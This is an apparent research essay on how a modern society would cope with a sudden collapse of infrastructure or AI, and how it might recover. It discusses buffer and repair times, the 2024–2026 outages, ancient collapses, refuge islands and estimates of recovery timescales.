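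Local fuel could keep some machines running. For Palmerston North, Boyd and Wilson calculate that 110 hectares of canola, an oilseed, could provide enough biodiesel to farm the 1,140 hectares of potatoes. The city would have to build a small refinery in advance. Their plan deals with a loss of trade but still relies on modern farming, so it would feed fewer people if electricity and fertiliser were gone too.

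Resilient foods are foods people could produce when ordinary farming fails. Richards examines the extreme case in which every crop dies but industry survives, and finds that edible bacteria grown on natural gas could feed the United States. The factories would cost about $530 billion and use about 16 percent of the country's annual gas production and 6 percent of its electricity. Companies already make such bacteria, mostly for animal feed, but current versions don't provide complete nutrition. The plan wouldn't work in a global catastrophic infrastructure loss, because it depends on the industry that would have failed.

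For that case, researchers propose simpler methods. People could press protein from leaves, farm seaweed, run engines on gas from heated wood or fit cargo ships with sails. Nobody has done any of these at close to the necessary scale, and some need equipment that would be much easier to make beforehand.

Cuba and North Korea fared very differently after losing Soviet support in the 1990s, which suggests that how well a country coped would depend heavily on its own choices. Moersdorf and colleagues see the first year as the time to prepare, because tractors would still have fuel while people built carts, trained cattle and saved seed. If a government spent that year waiting for the power to come back, farmers would begin the second planting season without fuel and with few carts or trained cattle to replace their tractors.

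## Comparing the speed of failure with the speed of repair

How much a sudden failure hurts people depends on how buffer time compares with repair time. Buffer time is how long stocks and backup supplies can meet a need after the normal supply stops. The world's stored grain would last for months, but the fuel in a hospital's generator may not last a week. Repair time is how long it takes to restore the failed service. Serious harm begins when repair time exceeds buffer time.

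If S is the stock, u the amount people use each day and p the amount that still arrives each day, the buffer time in days is:

B = S / (u − p)

Even partial service can give people much more time to make repairs. If the pumps fail in a town that uses 5 million litres of water a day and has 10 million in its tanks, the water lasts two days. If a small generator keeps pumping 3 million litres a day into the tanks, it lasts five days. If people also cut their use to 3 million litres a day, the tanks don't run dry.

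Anything that needs several supplies at once stops working when the first one runs out. During New York's blackout of July 1977, emergency power ran some lifts and the fire pumps at the World Trade Center, but the building stayed closed because it had no running water or ventilation. Corwin and Miles (1978) describe this in *Impact Assessment of the 1977 New York City Blackout*, a study for the US Department of Energy.

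People also rarely know how long repairs will take when an outage starts. Practical Engineering (2022), a website about infrastructure, points out that the collapse of an entire grid can feel like any other power cut for the first few hours. People who expect the power to return by evening will not ration water.

### How long supplies last

Petermann and colleagues (2011) interviewed experts in Germany about what would happen, sector by sector, in a long and widespread blackout. Jehn, in *The consequences of large scale blackouts*, summarises their book in English and calls it the most comprehensive analysis he has found. The book's times are informed judgements, because the team did no modelling. The table combines these times with advice from the U.S. Air Force to military families, estimates from DomPrep, a publication for emergency managers, and the FAO figure for grain.

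| Supply | How long it lasts without mains power | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pumped city water | Almost no time on high ground, longer where water flows downhill | Jehn |
| Chilled and frozen food at home | 4 hours in a closed fridge, 48 hours in a full freezer | U.S. Air Force |
| Fuel for private cars | About a day before driving falls sharply, because filling stations can't pump | Jehn |
| Food in shops | A few days | Jehn, DomPrep |
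| Hospital power | A week at most for most backup generators | DomPrep |
| World grain reserves | About four months at normal use | FAO |

The largest reserve is also the furthest from the people who would need it. Petermann and colleagues saw a similar problem in Germany, where they thought the stocks of food and fuel were large enough but kept in too few places.

Some governments now set targets for buffer time. In October 2026 Britain urged households to keep three days' worth of water, food and cash, and reports said the Pentagon wanted every major base in the 48 contiguous states to be able to run on its own for at least 90 days. Lichtenberg (2026) describes both in *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready in October*.

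### A city without power for a day, a week and a month

Suppose a German city of a million people loses power in a nationwide blackout. Electric trains stop within minutes, some of them between stations, and traffic lights go out. Landline phones fail at once or within hours, and mobile networks follow as people overload them and the batteries at their masts run down. Homes on high ground lose water. By the end of the first day, health care is much worse, but most people are only uncomfortable. If the power returns at that point, the city has to deal with spoiled food, stranded passengers, and perhaps a few deaths among people who rely on medical equipment at home.

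After a week, nearly every buffer in the table except grain has run out. The shops are empty, cash machines don't work, and some firms can't pay their bills. Dialysis centres and nursing homes have had to move at least some of their patients, though it is unclear where the patients could go. Petermann and colleagues expected medical care to break down completely within the week, even with help from the surrounding region.

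Water would be harder to deliver than food. Germany has 5,200 emergency wells, built for wartime, which could supply an average of 15 litres per person a day. If the city had no such wells, supplying that much would take 15,000 tonnes of water a day, or 750 loads in 20-tonne lorries. A daily ration of 2,100 kilocalories weighs about 0.6 kilograms as grain, so food for the whole city would need only 30 loads a day, although many residents would have no way to cook it.

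No one can predict with confidence what the city would be like after a month. Petermann and colleagues thought that most forecasts past the first week were impossible. Sewers might start to block because too little water was flowing through them. Jehn also describes a model by Blouin and colleagues (2024) in which the United States loses 60 percent of its grid capacity. In the pessimistic version, the food available to people falls below half its normal level. The model matched a week-long blackout in Venezuela, but that is weak evidence for a forecast of several months. Unless lorries kept arriving or many people left, the German city would probably do worse, because it has lost all its power.

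If the city lost its AI but kept its power, taps, fridges and hospital lights would keep working unless AI ran the pumps or the grid. But if AI scheduled the food lorries, the shops would still have only a few days of stock. The repair time to compare with those few days would be how long dispatchers took to organise deliveries by phone and spreadsheet, even if engineers needed a month to restore the AI.

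### Three failures in 2024 and 2025

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. The update made CrowdStrike's software look for a twenty-first item in a list of twenty, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it had already disabled about 8.5 million machines by Microsoft's estimate, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks.

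Withdrawing the update did not fix the computers that had already crashed. Someone had to restart many of them in a special mode and delete the bad file. Repairing 8.5 million machines at fifteen minutes each would take more than two million hours. CrowdStrike said that about 99 percent of its Windows software was running again after ten days. Delta Air Lines took much longer to recover than most other airlines, cancelling around 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-assignment system could not catch up. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft.

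The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 happened much faster. Voltage rose too high in the Spanish grid, power stations disconnected to avoid damage, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. Within about half a minute, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power. Operators restarted the grid using hydroelectric stations and electricity from France and Morocco. The main transmission network was working again after about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

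Spain's main employers' federation estimated that the blackout cost €1.6 billion, about 0.1 percent of the country's annual output. Most people's power returned within hours, but the authorities linked several deaths to the blackout, including those of a family poisoned by fumes from their backup generator.

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted apps, banks and games in many countries. Copies of an automated program that maintained internet addresses interfered with one another and left a blank entry for a major database service in Virginia. The database was still working, but other software could no longer find it. Engineers corrected the entry by hand in under three hours. By then, other Amazon services that relied on the database had failed or built up long backlogs, and a full recovery took about 15 hours. CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, estimated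 insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million, a range that shows how hard it is to measure the harm from even a well-documented outage.

### The outages of November 2026

A string of outages in November 2026 looked to many people like the start of something bigger. On the 11th or 12th, depending on the report, Microsoft's email and workplace services failed for more than 450 million users, according to *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026). Microsoft blamed a failure during a server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer. It restored service after about 24 hours, according to Inland News Today's *Costco shoppers panic-buy water, generators after freak outages* (2026).

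On the 13th, the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The transportation secretary said the trouble came from a contractor's mistake or a faulty router during work to replace old copper lines with optical fibre.

Three days later, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and United Airlines had problems with its tools for communicating with pilots. On the 17th, Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages. Apple blamed an internal update, and the NSA lost an internal classified network during routine maintenance.

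*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that neither the government nor the companies found evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of a connection, according to *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (Waldvogel, 2026). Microsoft said that neither AI nor AI agents had caused its outage. Hackers did breach a CIA system, but it held no classified information.

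AI probably contributed indirectly. Security researchers now use it to find flaws in widely used software, and organisations then hurry to install the patches. In October 2026 the US cybersecurity agency called for immediate patching of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70 percent of websites. Hackers can study a patch to work out which flaw it repairs, and Google reported that some now use AI to do this. Organisations therefore have to race to install a patch before hackers exploit the flaw. Testing the patch for a month may leave an organisation open to attack for that month, but installing it overnight may break the organisation's own systems. In *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, Barmann (2026) expects this to happen many more times.

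The clearest example is the NSA, where patching after the PHP alert left some systems unable to restart, according to the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes press reports that experts blame most of the failures on repairs to flaws found by AI. The publicly stated causes of the other failures support this less well. Microsoft began installing its network fix before the October alerts and did not say what the fix was for, and the air traffic failure came from work on cables.

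Mathis also quotes a description of the cluster as a "lumpy coincidence". Whether coincidence is plausible depends on how often such failures normally happen. If unrelated outages of this size happened at random about once a week, roughly one year in six would include a calendar week with five or more. At one a month, such a week would occur only once in several thousand years. Once a cluster is in the news, journalists also report smaller failures, so the count may be inflated. Hurried patching could also have made outages more common everywhere, which would make a cluster more likely even if no outage caused another.

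Shoppers prepared for worse. By mid-November, 21 of the 26 high-priced generators on Costco's website had sold out, and Survival Frog, a seller of emergency food and equipment, said its sales had risen 450 percent. Lichtenberg points out that the buying began more than two weeks before Microsoft's failure, around the time of the PHP alert and the British government's advice to stock up, although headlines linked it to the outages.

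Stockpiling can help or hurt, depending on when people do it. If they stock up over several weeks while lorries still run, shops can refill their shelves and households can last longer without deliveries. If everyone buys twice as much as usual after deliveries have stopped, a shop with three days of stock is empty in a day and a half. The city has the same amount of food, but people who arrive late get none.

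### Why quick failures have had quick repairs

The failures of 2024 to 2026 began within seconds or hours, and most of the affected services were back within about a day. A household with the three days of supplies that Britain recommends would have got through any of them. Repairs after CrowdStrike's update took longest, but the update did not shut down power or water on a large scale.

The repairs were quick partly because the equipment survived. In Spain and Portugal, automatic devices suddenly disconnected power stations before the voltage could damage them. Those disconnections spread the blackout, but they also left operators with working machines to restart. Software can fail across the world within minutes because it is easy to copy, and for the same reason a company can often distribute a correction quickly.

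People who understood the systems were also available, and they had working tools. Amazon's automation could not undo its own mistake, so engineers had to fix it. The pattern might not hold if firms had no such engineers, or if the engineers could not work without the service that had failed. Four episodes are also a small sample, and repairs can take months, as they did in Puerto Rico's blackout after Hurricane Maria.

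### Damaged equipment

Jehn, summarizing the German study, writes that a prolonged blackout would probably require destroying parts that are hard to replace. The usual example is large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances. Manufacturers build many of them to order, and a new one can weigh hundreds of tonnes and take a year or more to arrive. A utility that lost one might work around it or install a spare. But if many utilities lost several each, they would all be ordering from the same few factories.

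Bad commands can destroy equipment as well as switch it off. In 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by repeatedly disconnecting it from the grid and reconnecting it out of step. An AI controller could do something similar by mistake, particularly if it had also replaced the simple protective devices that would normally intervene, though this is conjecture. The possibility is a good reason to keep those devices separate from the AI, because an operator may recover from losing only a controller in hours but may need a year to recover from losing its transformers.

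### When the repair needs the thing that failed

Repairs can also stall when two systems each need the other to restart. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, since AI helps to run the power and communications networks that its data centres need.

On a smaller scale, repairs have already been delayed because they depended on the systems that had failed. Some companies hit by the CrowdStrike update needed recovery keys to unlock their encrypted computers, but they had stored the keys on servers that had also crashed. In October 2021 Facebook accidentally disconnected its own network, which also disabled the internal tools its engineers would have used to fix it. They had to travel to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down, and the outage lasted about six hours.

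On a larger scale, a national grid and its communications networks depend on each other. To restart a dead grid, operators begin with a few stations that can start without outside power, such as hydroelectric dams. They use these to start larger stations, then reconnect customers a block at a time, keeping supply and demand in balance at every step. Finally, they join the separate live areas. Control rooms must communicate constantly during this process, while phone masts and network equipment run on draining batteries. When power returns to a district, fridges, water heaters and empty batteries all draw electricity at once, which can overload the grid and shut it down again.

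AI could speed up this work but also make it more fragile. Suppose a restart takes 30 hours with AI and ten days without it, and the data centre that runs the AI has 48 hours of generator fuel. The operators finish with 18 hours to spare. But if storm damage stretches the AI-assisted restart to 60 hours, the AI stops before the work is done, and the operators have to finish without it. Damage that added 30 hours to the AI-assisted restart could then extend the blackout by a week. If nobody remembers how to do the work without AI, the operators have to wait until someone brings fuel to the data centre, and the tanker drivers may need working roads, phones and filling stations to get there.

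These numbers are invented, and no national grid is known to have got stuck in this way because of AI. Operators could guard against the problem by keeping controls that work without AI and by practising a restart with the AI switched off. Pendleton and colleagues argue that such protections will become much more expensive once AI is deeply built into infrastructure. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Those utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

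### New York without electricity, in 1977 and 1877

New York's 1977 blackout began with a lightning strike at 8:37 p.m. Protective devices malfunctioned, the dispatcher lacked clear data, and people in different control rooms had trouble communicating. The system collapsed 59 minutes after the strike. People had almost an hour to save the grid and failed, so human control does not guarantee that a service will survive. The outage lasted about 25 hours and affected 9 million people according to Corwin and Miles, or 8 million according to Kaufman and Daly, who wrote about the blackout for Congress.

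The city's backups often worked poorly too. Hospitals had trouble starting and running their emergency generators, an early example of what Shelby calls a "fictional" fallback. Rescue crews struggled to refuel because fuel pumps needed electricity. But experienced subway dispatchers recognised surges on the line as a warning and had time to tell drivers to stop at the nearest station. As a result, the blackout caught only two trains between stations, and the city avoided a long rescue operation. A 1965 blackout had trapped thousands of passengers in the tunnels.

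Corwin and Miles counted 2,931 arrests, fewer than the 4,500 Kemp cited but more than the 647 on an ordinary day. There were also 1,037 fires. The study put the total cost at more than $350 million, nearly half of it from looting and arson.

The 1965 blackout is another reason to measure dependence by the trains, lifts and water pumps that stop rather than by looting. New Yorkers relied on electricity then too, but there was very little looting. However, the power was off for only about half as long as in 1977.

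By that test, Kemp is right that few New Yorkers would have noticed a loss of electricity in 1877. New York had no public electricity supply until 1882, so homes used gas or oil lamps and horses pulled the streetcars. The telegraph was the main exception, and losing it would have hurt railways, newspapers and stockbrokers more than most households. But New Yorkers relied heavily on horses. In the autumn of 1872, influenza struck most of the city's horses, and streetcars and deliveries nearly stopped until the animals recovered.

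New Yorkers had plenty of lamps in 1877 because they used them every night. By 1977 most homes had only candles and flashlights, and nobody kept horses as a backup for the subway. A water company could test whether it depends on AI as much as New York depended on electricity in 1977 by switching the AI off for an afternoon, with engineers standing by, and seeing what stops working.

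## Finding out who could help or rebuild

In 2025 Spanish operators restarted their grid partly with electricity from France and Morocco, which the blackout had spared. An outside society can help in the same way after a collapse, and ancient survivors often had one nearby. After a worldwide AI failure, help would have to come from countries that could manage without AI and still had food, fuel or machines to spare.

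### What outsiders did after ancient collapses

Around 1210 BC the pharaoh Merneptah recorded that he had shipped grain to the Hittites to keep their land alive, but their empire fell within a few decades. Around 1177 BC Ramesses III fought off invaders whom historians call the Sea Peoples. He claimed to have settled his captives in Egyptian fortresses, so some of the migrants Egypt took in were prisoners.

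Some long-distance trade also survived. *The Story of Wenamun*, set around 1070 BC, tells how an Egyptian official went to Byblos, in what is now Lebanon, to get cedar. The local prince kept him waiting until Egypt sent payment. Scholars disagree about whether the story is a real report, but its writer assumed that ships still sailed and that a pharaoh's name no longer impressed foreign rulers.

Assyria, in what is now northern Iraq, kept its monarchy and scribes through the crisis. One of its kings reached the Mediterranean and took tribute from its ports around 1100 BC. Assyria then lost much of its land and did not dominate the region until the ninth century. Its scribes kept copying older literature, and much of what survives of the *Epic of Gilgamesh* comes from a royal library at Nineveh. The Greeks lost writing along with their palaces and regained it about four centuries later by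 adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, who lived in ports such as Byblos.

The Eastern Roman Empire tried to retake the West by force. The emperor Justinian's army conquered North Africa in about a year, but his war in Italy lasted from 535 to 554 and wrecked cities that had come through the fall of the western emperor fairly well. For many Italians, the war was probably worse than the collapse it was meant to reverse. Soon afterwards, the Lombards invaded and took much of Italy.

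The East helped more through trade and learning. Around AD 500, its ships still brought wine and fine pottery as far as Cornwall. Its scribes copied most of the ancient Greek literature that survives, and Justinian's lawyers compiled the Roman law that Italian scholars began studying again in the late eleventh century.

Davies describes how a volcanic eruption in 536 dimmed the sun for almost two years and cooled the world by up to 2.7 degrees Celsius. Two more eruptions and the plague of 541 followed. Both the Eastern Roman Empire and the Sasanian Empire in Persia went into crisis, and over the next century the Sasanians collapsed completely. Arab invaders finished them off, but Davies also credits the Arabs with reviving the complex societies of the Middle East and Iran.

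The Arabs who conquered Byzantine and Persian territory in the seventh century could revive it quickly because they took over institutions that still worked. For about two generations they let local clerks keep running the tax offices in Greek and Persian. From the eighth century, scholars in Baghdad translated Greek works on medicine, mathematics and astronomy into Arabic, and in the twelfth century translators in Spain and Italy put many of them into Latin.

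The books reached western Europe some seven hundred years after its last emperor lost his throne. They helped greatly with later recovery but came too late for anyone who lived through the collapse. Only food, refuge, trade and a working administration could help those people in time, and outsiders usually provided them in exchange for tribute, taxes or land.

### Two conclusions from one argument

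Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an anonymous review of Tainter's book, explains the contrast behind his claim that strong neighbours prevent collapse. The Western Roman Empire left small splinter states that no rival immediately absorbed, while strong rivals took Byzantine and Ottoman territory piece by piece. A province that changes hands still has tax collectors, courts and garrisons, so it loses its ruler but little of its complexity. The Maya and the Mycenaeans had no outside power both near enough and strong enough to step in, and their collapses lasted for centuries.

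The same reasoning supports two opposite predictions for a world full of complex states. One is that trouble will strike unevenly and the healthier regions will restore the others. Davies's example is the role of the United States in the twentieth century. The other is that all the strong states will fail together, leaving nobody to restore them. Davies thinks some form of civilisation would almost certainly revive even then, but not a technologically advanced one.

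Which prediction is right depends on whether any strong society escapes and on how much it can spare. Suppose everyone normally has the same income, a failure hits a share f of the world's people, and each victim needs help worth a share a of normal income. The people who escaped would have to give up this share of their own income:

g = a × f / (1 − f)

A strong society can survive and still be much too small to rescue the rest. If each victim needs help worth 20 percent of normal income, everyone else must give up about 2 percent of their income when a tenth of the world fails and 20 percent when half fails. When nine-tenths fails, they would have to give up 180 percent, which is impossible.

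The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten thinks events proved Tainter wrong soon after he published his book in 1988, when the Soviet Union broke up and no neighbour absorbed it. A defender could reply that the new states remained complex and that several relied on foreign loans, so outsiders propped them up much as Tainter expected. That reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any contact with a richer country could count as propping up.

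The reviewer also points out that, by Tainter's own account, some territories cost more to govern than they yield. A strong neighbour might therefore stay out of a ruined country. Tainter's argument explains why a rival would seize a weak but valuable state, but it gives much less reason to expect a rival to provide expensive help to a state not worth taking. After an AI failure, a country with working transformer factories might sell to the highest bidder or keep every transformer for itself.

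### Who uses AI, and who doesn't

The best international figures on AI use come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, such as chatbots. In the second quarter of 2026 the share was 18.8 percent worldwide, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the data. It was 28.8 percent in the Global North (mostly richer countries) and 16.2 percent in the Global South. The gap between them had widened from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6.

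Differences between countries are much larger. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reported that 70.1 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 31.3 percent in the United States. An earlier edition, the *AI Diffusion Report*, put usage below 10 percent in some of the poorest countries in Africa and Asia.

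More than four-fifths of working-age people therefore did not use generative AI in mid-2026. Many of these outsiders don't use it because they are poor, which would limit how much they could help. Microsoft says that nearly four billion people lack the basics that AI requires, and the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supply, internet connections and skills among the obstacles. A country without reliable power could not send much electrical equipment or many engineers to other countries.

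The figures also measure use rather than dependence. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once in three months counts as a user. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) explains that AI inside other software is not counted. A country could therefore score low even if AI ran its power grid. New Zealand is an example of high use without deep dependence. *New Zealand firms struggle to scale AI across business* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey in which 91 percent of organisations used AI but only 4 percent said it had transformed their core operations, down from 8 percent a year earlier.

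The data are weakest for some of the countries most likely to be outsiders. Coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China is limited. Where Microsoft has too little data on a country, it assigns the regional average. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that this affects many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Some countries that appear to use little AI therefore have no estimate of their own.

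### Islands as refuges

Researchers who look for places that could survive a global disaster often choose islands. In 2021 Nick King and Aled Jones compared countries by farmland per person, distance from large populations, and domestic energy and manufacturing. Their five best candidates were New Zealand, Iceland, the United Kingdom, Australia and Ireland. In 2022 Boyd and Wilson asked which islands could survive a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. They first checked which islands could still feed themselves, then compared them on broader measures of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu did best.

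Four of King and Jones's five candidate refuges were among the eleven heaviest users of AI in Microsoft's ranking for the first quarter of 2026. Ireland came fourth with 48.4 percent, New Zealand seventh with 43.0, the United Kingdom eighth with 42.2 and Australia eleventh with 39.5. An ocean can keep out infected travellers and hungry armies, but it doesn't stop a faulty software update from reaching these countries within seconds.

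The islands could still be useful as refuges from an AI failure. New Zealand exports food and gets most of its electricity from dams, wind and underground heat, so it would have substantial supplies of both if its utilities could run without AI. But the research on islands can't show whether those utilities could, because it covered other dangers.

Boyd and Wilson also found that having enough food might not save New Zealand. The country depends on imported fuel and makes few of the parts its machines need, so they warned that its society could break down quickly if trade stopped. New Zealand's only oil refinery closed in 2022. Farms would still have plenty of milk, but the lorries that collect it would run out of diesel.

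A country can be independent of AI without being independent of world trade, or the reverse. In Burundi, where farming is still the most common job, most people could probably get through an AI failure abroad and might even manage without much trade. But Burundi has little grain to spare and could not build a power station for another country. Singapore depends on both AI and trade, since nearly two-thirds of its working-age people use generative AI and it imports more than 90 percent of its food. New Zealand could feed itself without trade but would soon need fuel and spare parts.

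The most useful outsider would be a large industrial country whose AI kept running. Such a country is more likely to exist because American and Chinese AI are separate. If American services failed, China would still have factories that make electrical transformers, though it would need imported oil. If Chinese services failed, the United States could be the outsider. Figures on AI use don't show whether either government would offer help or trust the other's engineers inside its power stations, because those are political decisions.

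Help could also come from nearby, and the outside society providing it could be as small as one well-prepared city. A utility that had kept its old controls, for example, could send crews to a neighbouring one that had scrapped them, just as electricity companies already lend each other workers after storms.

### Whether industry could rise a second time

If no industrial region survived, people would have to rebuild industry from what was left in the ground and in the ruins. The American geochemist Harrison Brown warned in *The Challenge of Man's Future* (1954) that they might not be able to. Davies restates his argument in four steps:

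1. Industry needs large amounts of energy and metal.
2. People have already used up the best and most accessible fuels and ores.
3. They can reach what remains only with advanced machines and a great deal of energy.
4. If they lost the machines and the energy everywhere at once, they could not get the fuels and ores to make new ones.

Like Kemp, Davies pictures a ladder with its lower rungs missing. The argument is strong if all four of its steps hold. Most replies dispute the second and third steps by pointing to resources the argument leaves out.

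The reply about metals is the most convincing. Much of the copper people have mined still exists in cables, pipes and motors. Copper ore today typically contains well under 1 percent metal. At 0.6 percent, a miner has to dig about 170 tonnes of ore for a tonne of copper, while a scavenger could strip nearly pure copper from an abandoned office block. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery for the Forethought Foundation, notes that some iron and steel objects could last for thousands of years. In the 1980s, a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Survivors would still struggle to make precise engine parts, and rubber comes mainly from the tropics.

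Rodriguez wrote her study as a rough draft in 2019 and 2020 and later warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. Her case about coal is weaker than her case about metals. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice as much as Great Britain produced in 1850. It is a surface mine, so Rodriguez thinks people could reach its coal without especially advanced technology. But its owners use enormous machines to remove the earth above the coal and long trains to carry the coal away. A commenter at Existential Crunch accepts that some coal is still easy to reach, including in Germany, but assumes that miners took the easiest coal first.

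Charcoal is another possible fuel. Rodriguez points out that it burns hotter than coal and is renewable. But growing the wood for it takes a lot of land. The economic historian E. A. Wrigley's rule of thumb is that an acre of managed woodland gives as much heat in a year as a ton of coal. Replacing the roughly 50 million tons that Britain mined in 1850 would take about 50 million acres, nearly the whole area of Great Britain, and more if people turned the wood into charcoal first. A smaller population could run forges on charcoal, but it could not repeat the British industrial revolution on the same scale.

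Wind and water could supply some of the rest. According to Rodriguez, researchers who attached a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, slightly more than the energy an average European uses and a little over half of what an American uses. That would be plenty for a workshop, but giving everyone in a country as much energy as Europeans use now would take almost one such windmill per person.

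Depletion can slow people down without stopping them, as with sulphur. Chemists need it for sulphuric acid, which is used in fertiliser production and batteries, and people have already mined most of the easily reached volcanic deposits. Survivors could still get sulphur from pyrite, or fool's gold, but that takes more chemistry.

Survivors would also have knowledge that the first industrialists lacked. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Rodriguez counts about 900,000 of them in countries without nuclear weapons, and about 80,000 in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books last longest. With good tools and basic knowledge of soils and crop rotation, one farmer could feed five other people, which would free most of the population for other work.

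Books and surviving examples do not always preserve a skill. Rodriguez notes that builders mostly lost the art of making concrete until 1824, although Roman concrete buildings were standing the whole time. The Torres Islanders of Vanuatu lost the ability to make seagoing canoes. Much of a surgeon's or an engineer's skill comes from practice under someone who already has it. A world that had relied on AI for these skills might have fewer such teachers, and its manuals might be out of date.

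Rodriguez guesses that the remaining resources and salvage together could make recovery between half and one and a half times as fast as the original industrialization. Brown's argument is therefore a reason to expect a slower recovery and probably a smaller industrial society, but it does not show that industry could never return.

It also applies only after a much deeper loss than an AI failure would cause by itself. A mine that lost its scheduling software would still have its diggers, railway and coal. People would have to go without working industry long enough to lose the machines and skills as well. A single industrial region that escaped this loss could make new mining equipment and break the circle in the fourth step.

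### How long recovery might take

Estimates of recovery time usually start from the worst case, in which survivors have gone back to hunting and gathering. The P2P Foundation's *How Worlds Collapse* lists the contents of the book of that name, including Haydn Belfield's chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", which links recovery to the study of threats to humanity's whole future. The link matters because a collapse that people survived but never recovered from could be as final for later generations as extinction.

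Jehn (2024) divides recovery into three stages and estimates each from history.

| Stage | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | 2,000 years | How long farming took to establish itself in the Near East, and how long prehistoric populations took to regrow |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial society | 2,500 years | Growth of complexity in 23 regions covered by Seshat |
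| Pre-industrial to industrial society | 500 years | The falling share of workers in farming since about 1500 |

The stages total about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The estimate for the first stage has the weakest basis, because it draws on populations that regrew after shrinking, usually for 100 to 500 years, but that had not necessarily lost farming. Jehn also assumes favourable conditions, and people lived for roughly 200,000 years before anyone farmed. He thinks a return to pre-industrial life is likely but is unsure about the last stage, because industry arose only once, in Britain, and coal and ores have been lost.

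Rodriguez starts from that single industrial revolution and asks how long people would wait for one if history ran again. She treats it as equally likely in any year, so the wait follows the same curve as the survival of states under a constant hazard. Her best guess for the average wait after farming begins is 10,000 years, which gives a 90 percent range of about 500 to 30,000. If Britain's early start was luck that only one history in ten would repeat, the average rises to 90,000 years. She then judges that books, salvage and surviving skills would make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster. Dividing the two averages by those numbers roughly gives her final ranges of 100 to 3,700 years for the best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years for the pessimistic case.

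The most informative thing about these ranges is their width, because one event is very weak evidence of how often such events happen, and the speed-up is a judgement. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding technology from scratch, supervised Rodriguez's work. Rodriguez also drew heavily on research by Dartnell and Belfield, so agreement among the three would not be independent confirmation.

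She also puts the chance of eventual recovery at 97 to 99.99 percent. She takes the yearly risk of natural extinction as 1 in 870,000 and asks whether people would last long enough to recover. Over 3,700 years, that risk adds up to about 0.4 percent. But she assumes that people always recover if they survive, which Brown doubted. Rodriguez later came to think permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder.

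An AI failure would be very unlikely to send people back to hunting and gathering. If they lost industry but kept farming and writing, they would have to repeat only Jehn's last stage, which took 500 years when nobody had a working example to copy. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 percent to 25 percent in 50 years because it could use technology and knowledge from countries that had already industrialised. Jehn expects no such help after a global collapse, but a single surviving industrial region willing to sell its machines could shorten recovery from centuries to decades.

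## Using modern breakdowns as a closer comparison

When an ancient case lacks a condition that a lesson depends on, the solution is to find another case that has it. Rome and the Maya are most clearly poor comparisons on food, because so many of their people farmed. Urban, industrial populations that suddenly lost something they relied on, such as fuel, electricity or a working government, are a better guide to what losing AI would do to people in cities.

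Friedrichs (2012) used this method in *Peak Oil Futures* to ask what would happen if world oil production declined permanently. Nothing comparable had happened worldwide, so he studied countries that had lost, or expected to lose, a fifth or more of their oil, and called them "proxy" cases. A proxy can resemble the feared event in only some respects. Puerto Rico, for example, lost electricity as suddenly as a country might lose AI, but it could still get help from the rest of the United States.

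### Cuba and North Korea without Soviet oil

Cuba and North Korea relied on cheap Soviet oil and lost it around 1991. The CIA estimated that Cuba's fuel imports fell by 71 percent between 1989 and 1993. The country had been importing about half its food, and its foreign trade shrank by 80 percent, according to *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances*, a study of allergies in Cuban children. Surveys cited in *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans* found that people in Havana and Cienfuegos ate 2,899 kilocalories a day in 1988 and 1,863 in 1993.

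Buses stopped, factories stood idle and the power went off without warning. Some people kept chickens in their flats or ate grapefruit peel instead of beef. Vitamin deficiency caused an epidemic of optic nerve damage, and deaths from infectious diseases rose. Friedrichs writes that Cubans were not dying of starvation. That seems right about mass famine, though hunger may have contributed to some deaths from infection. The economy did not fully recover until after 2000.

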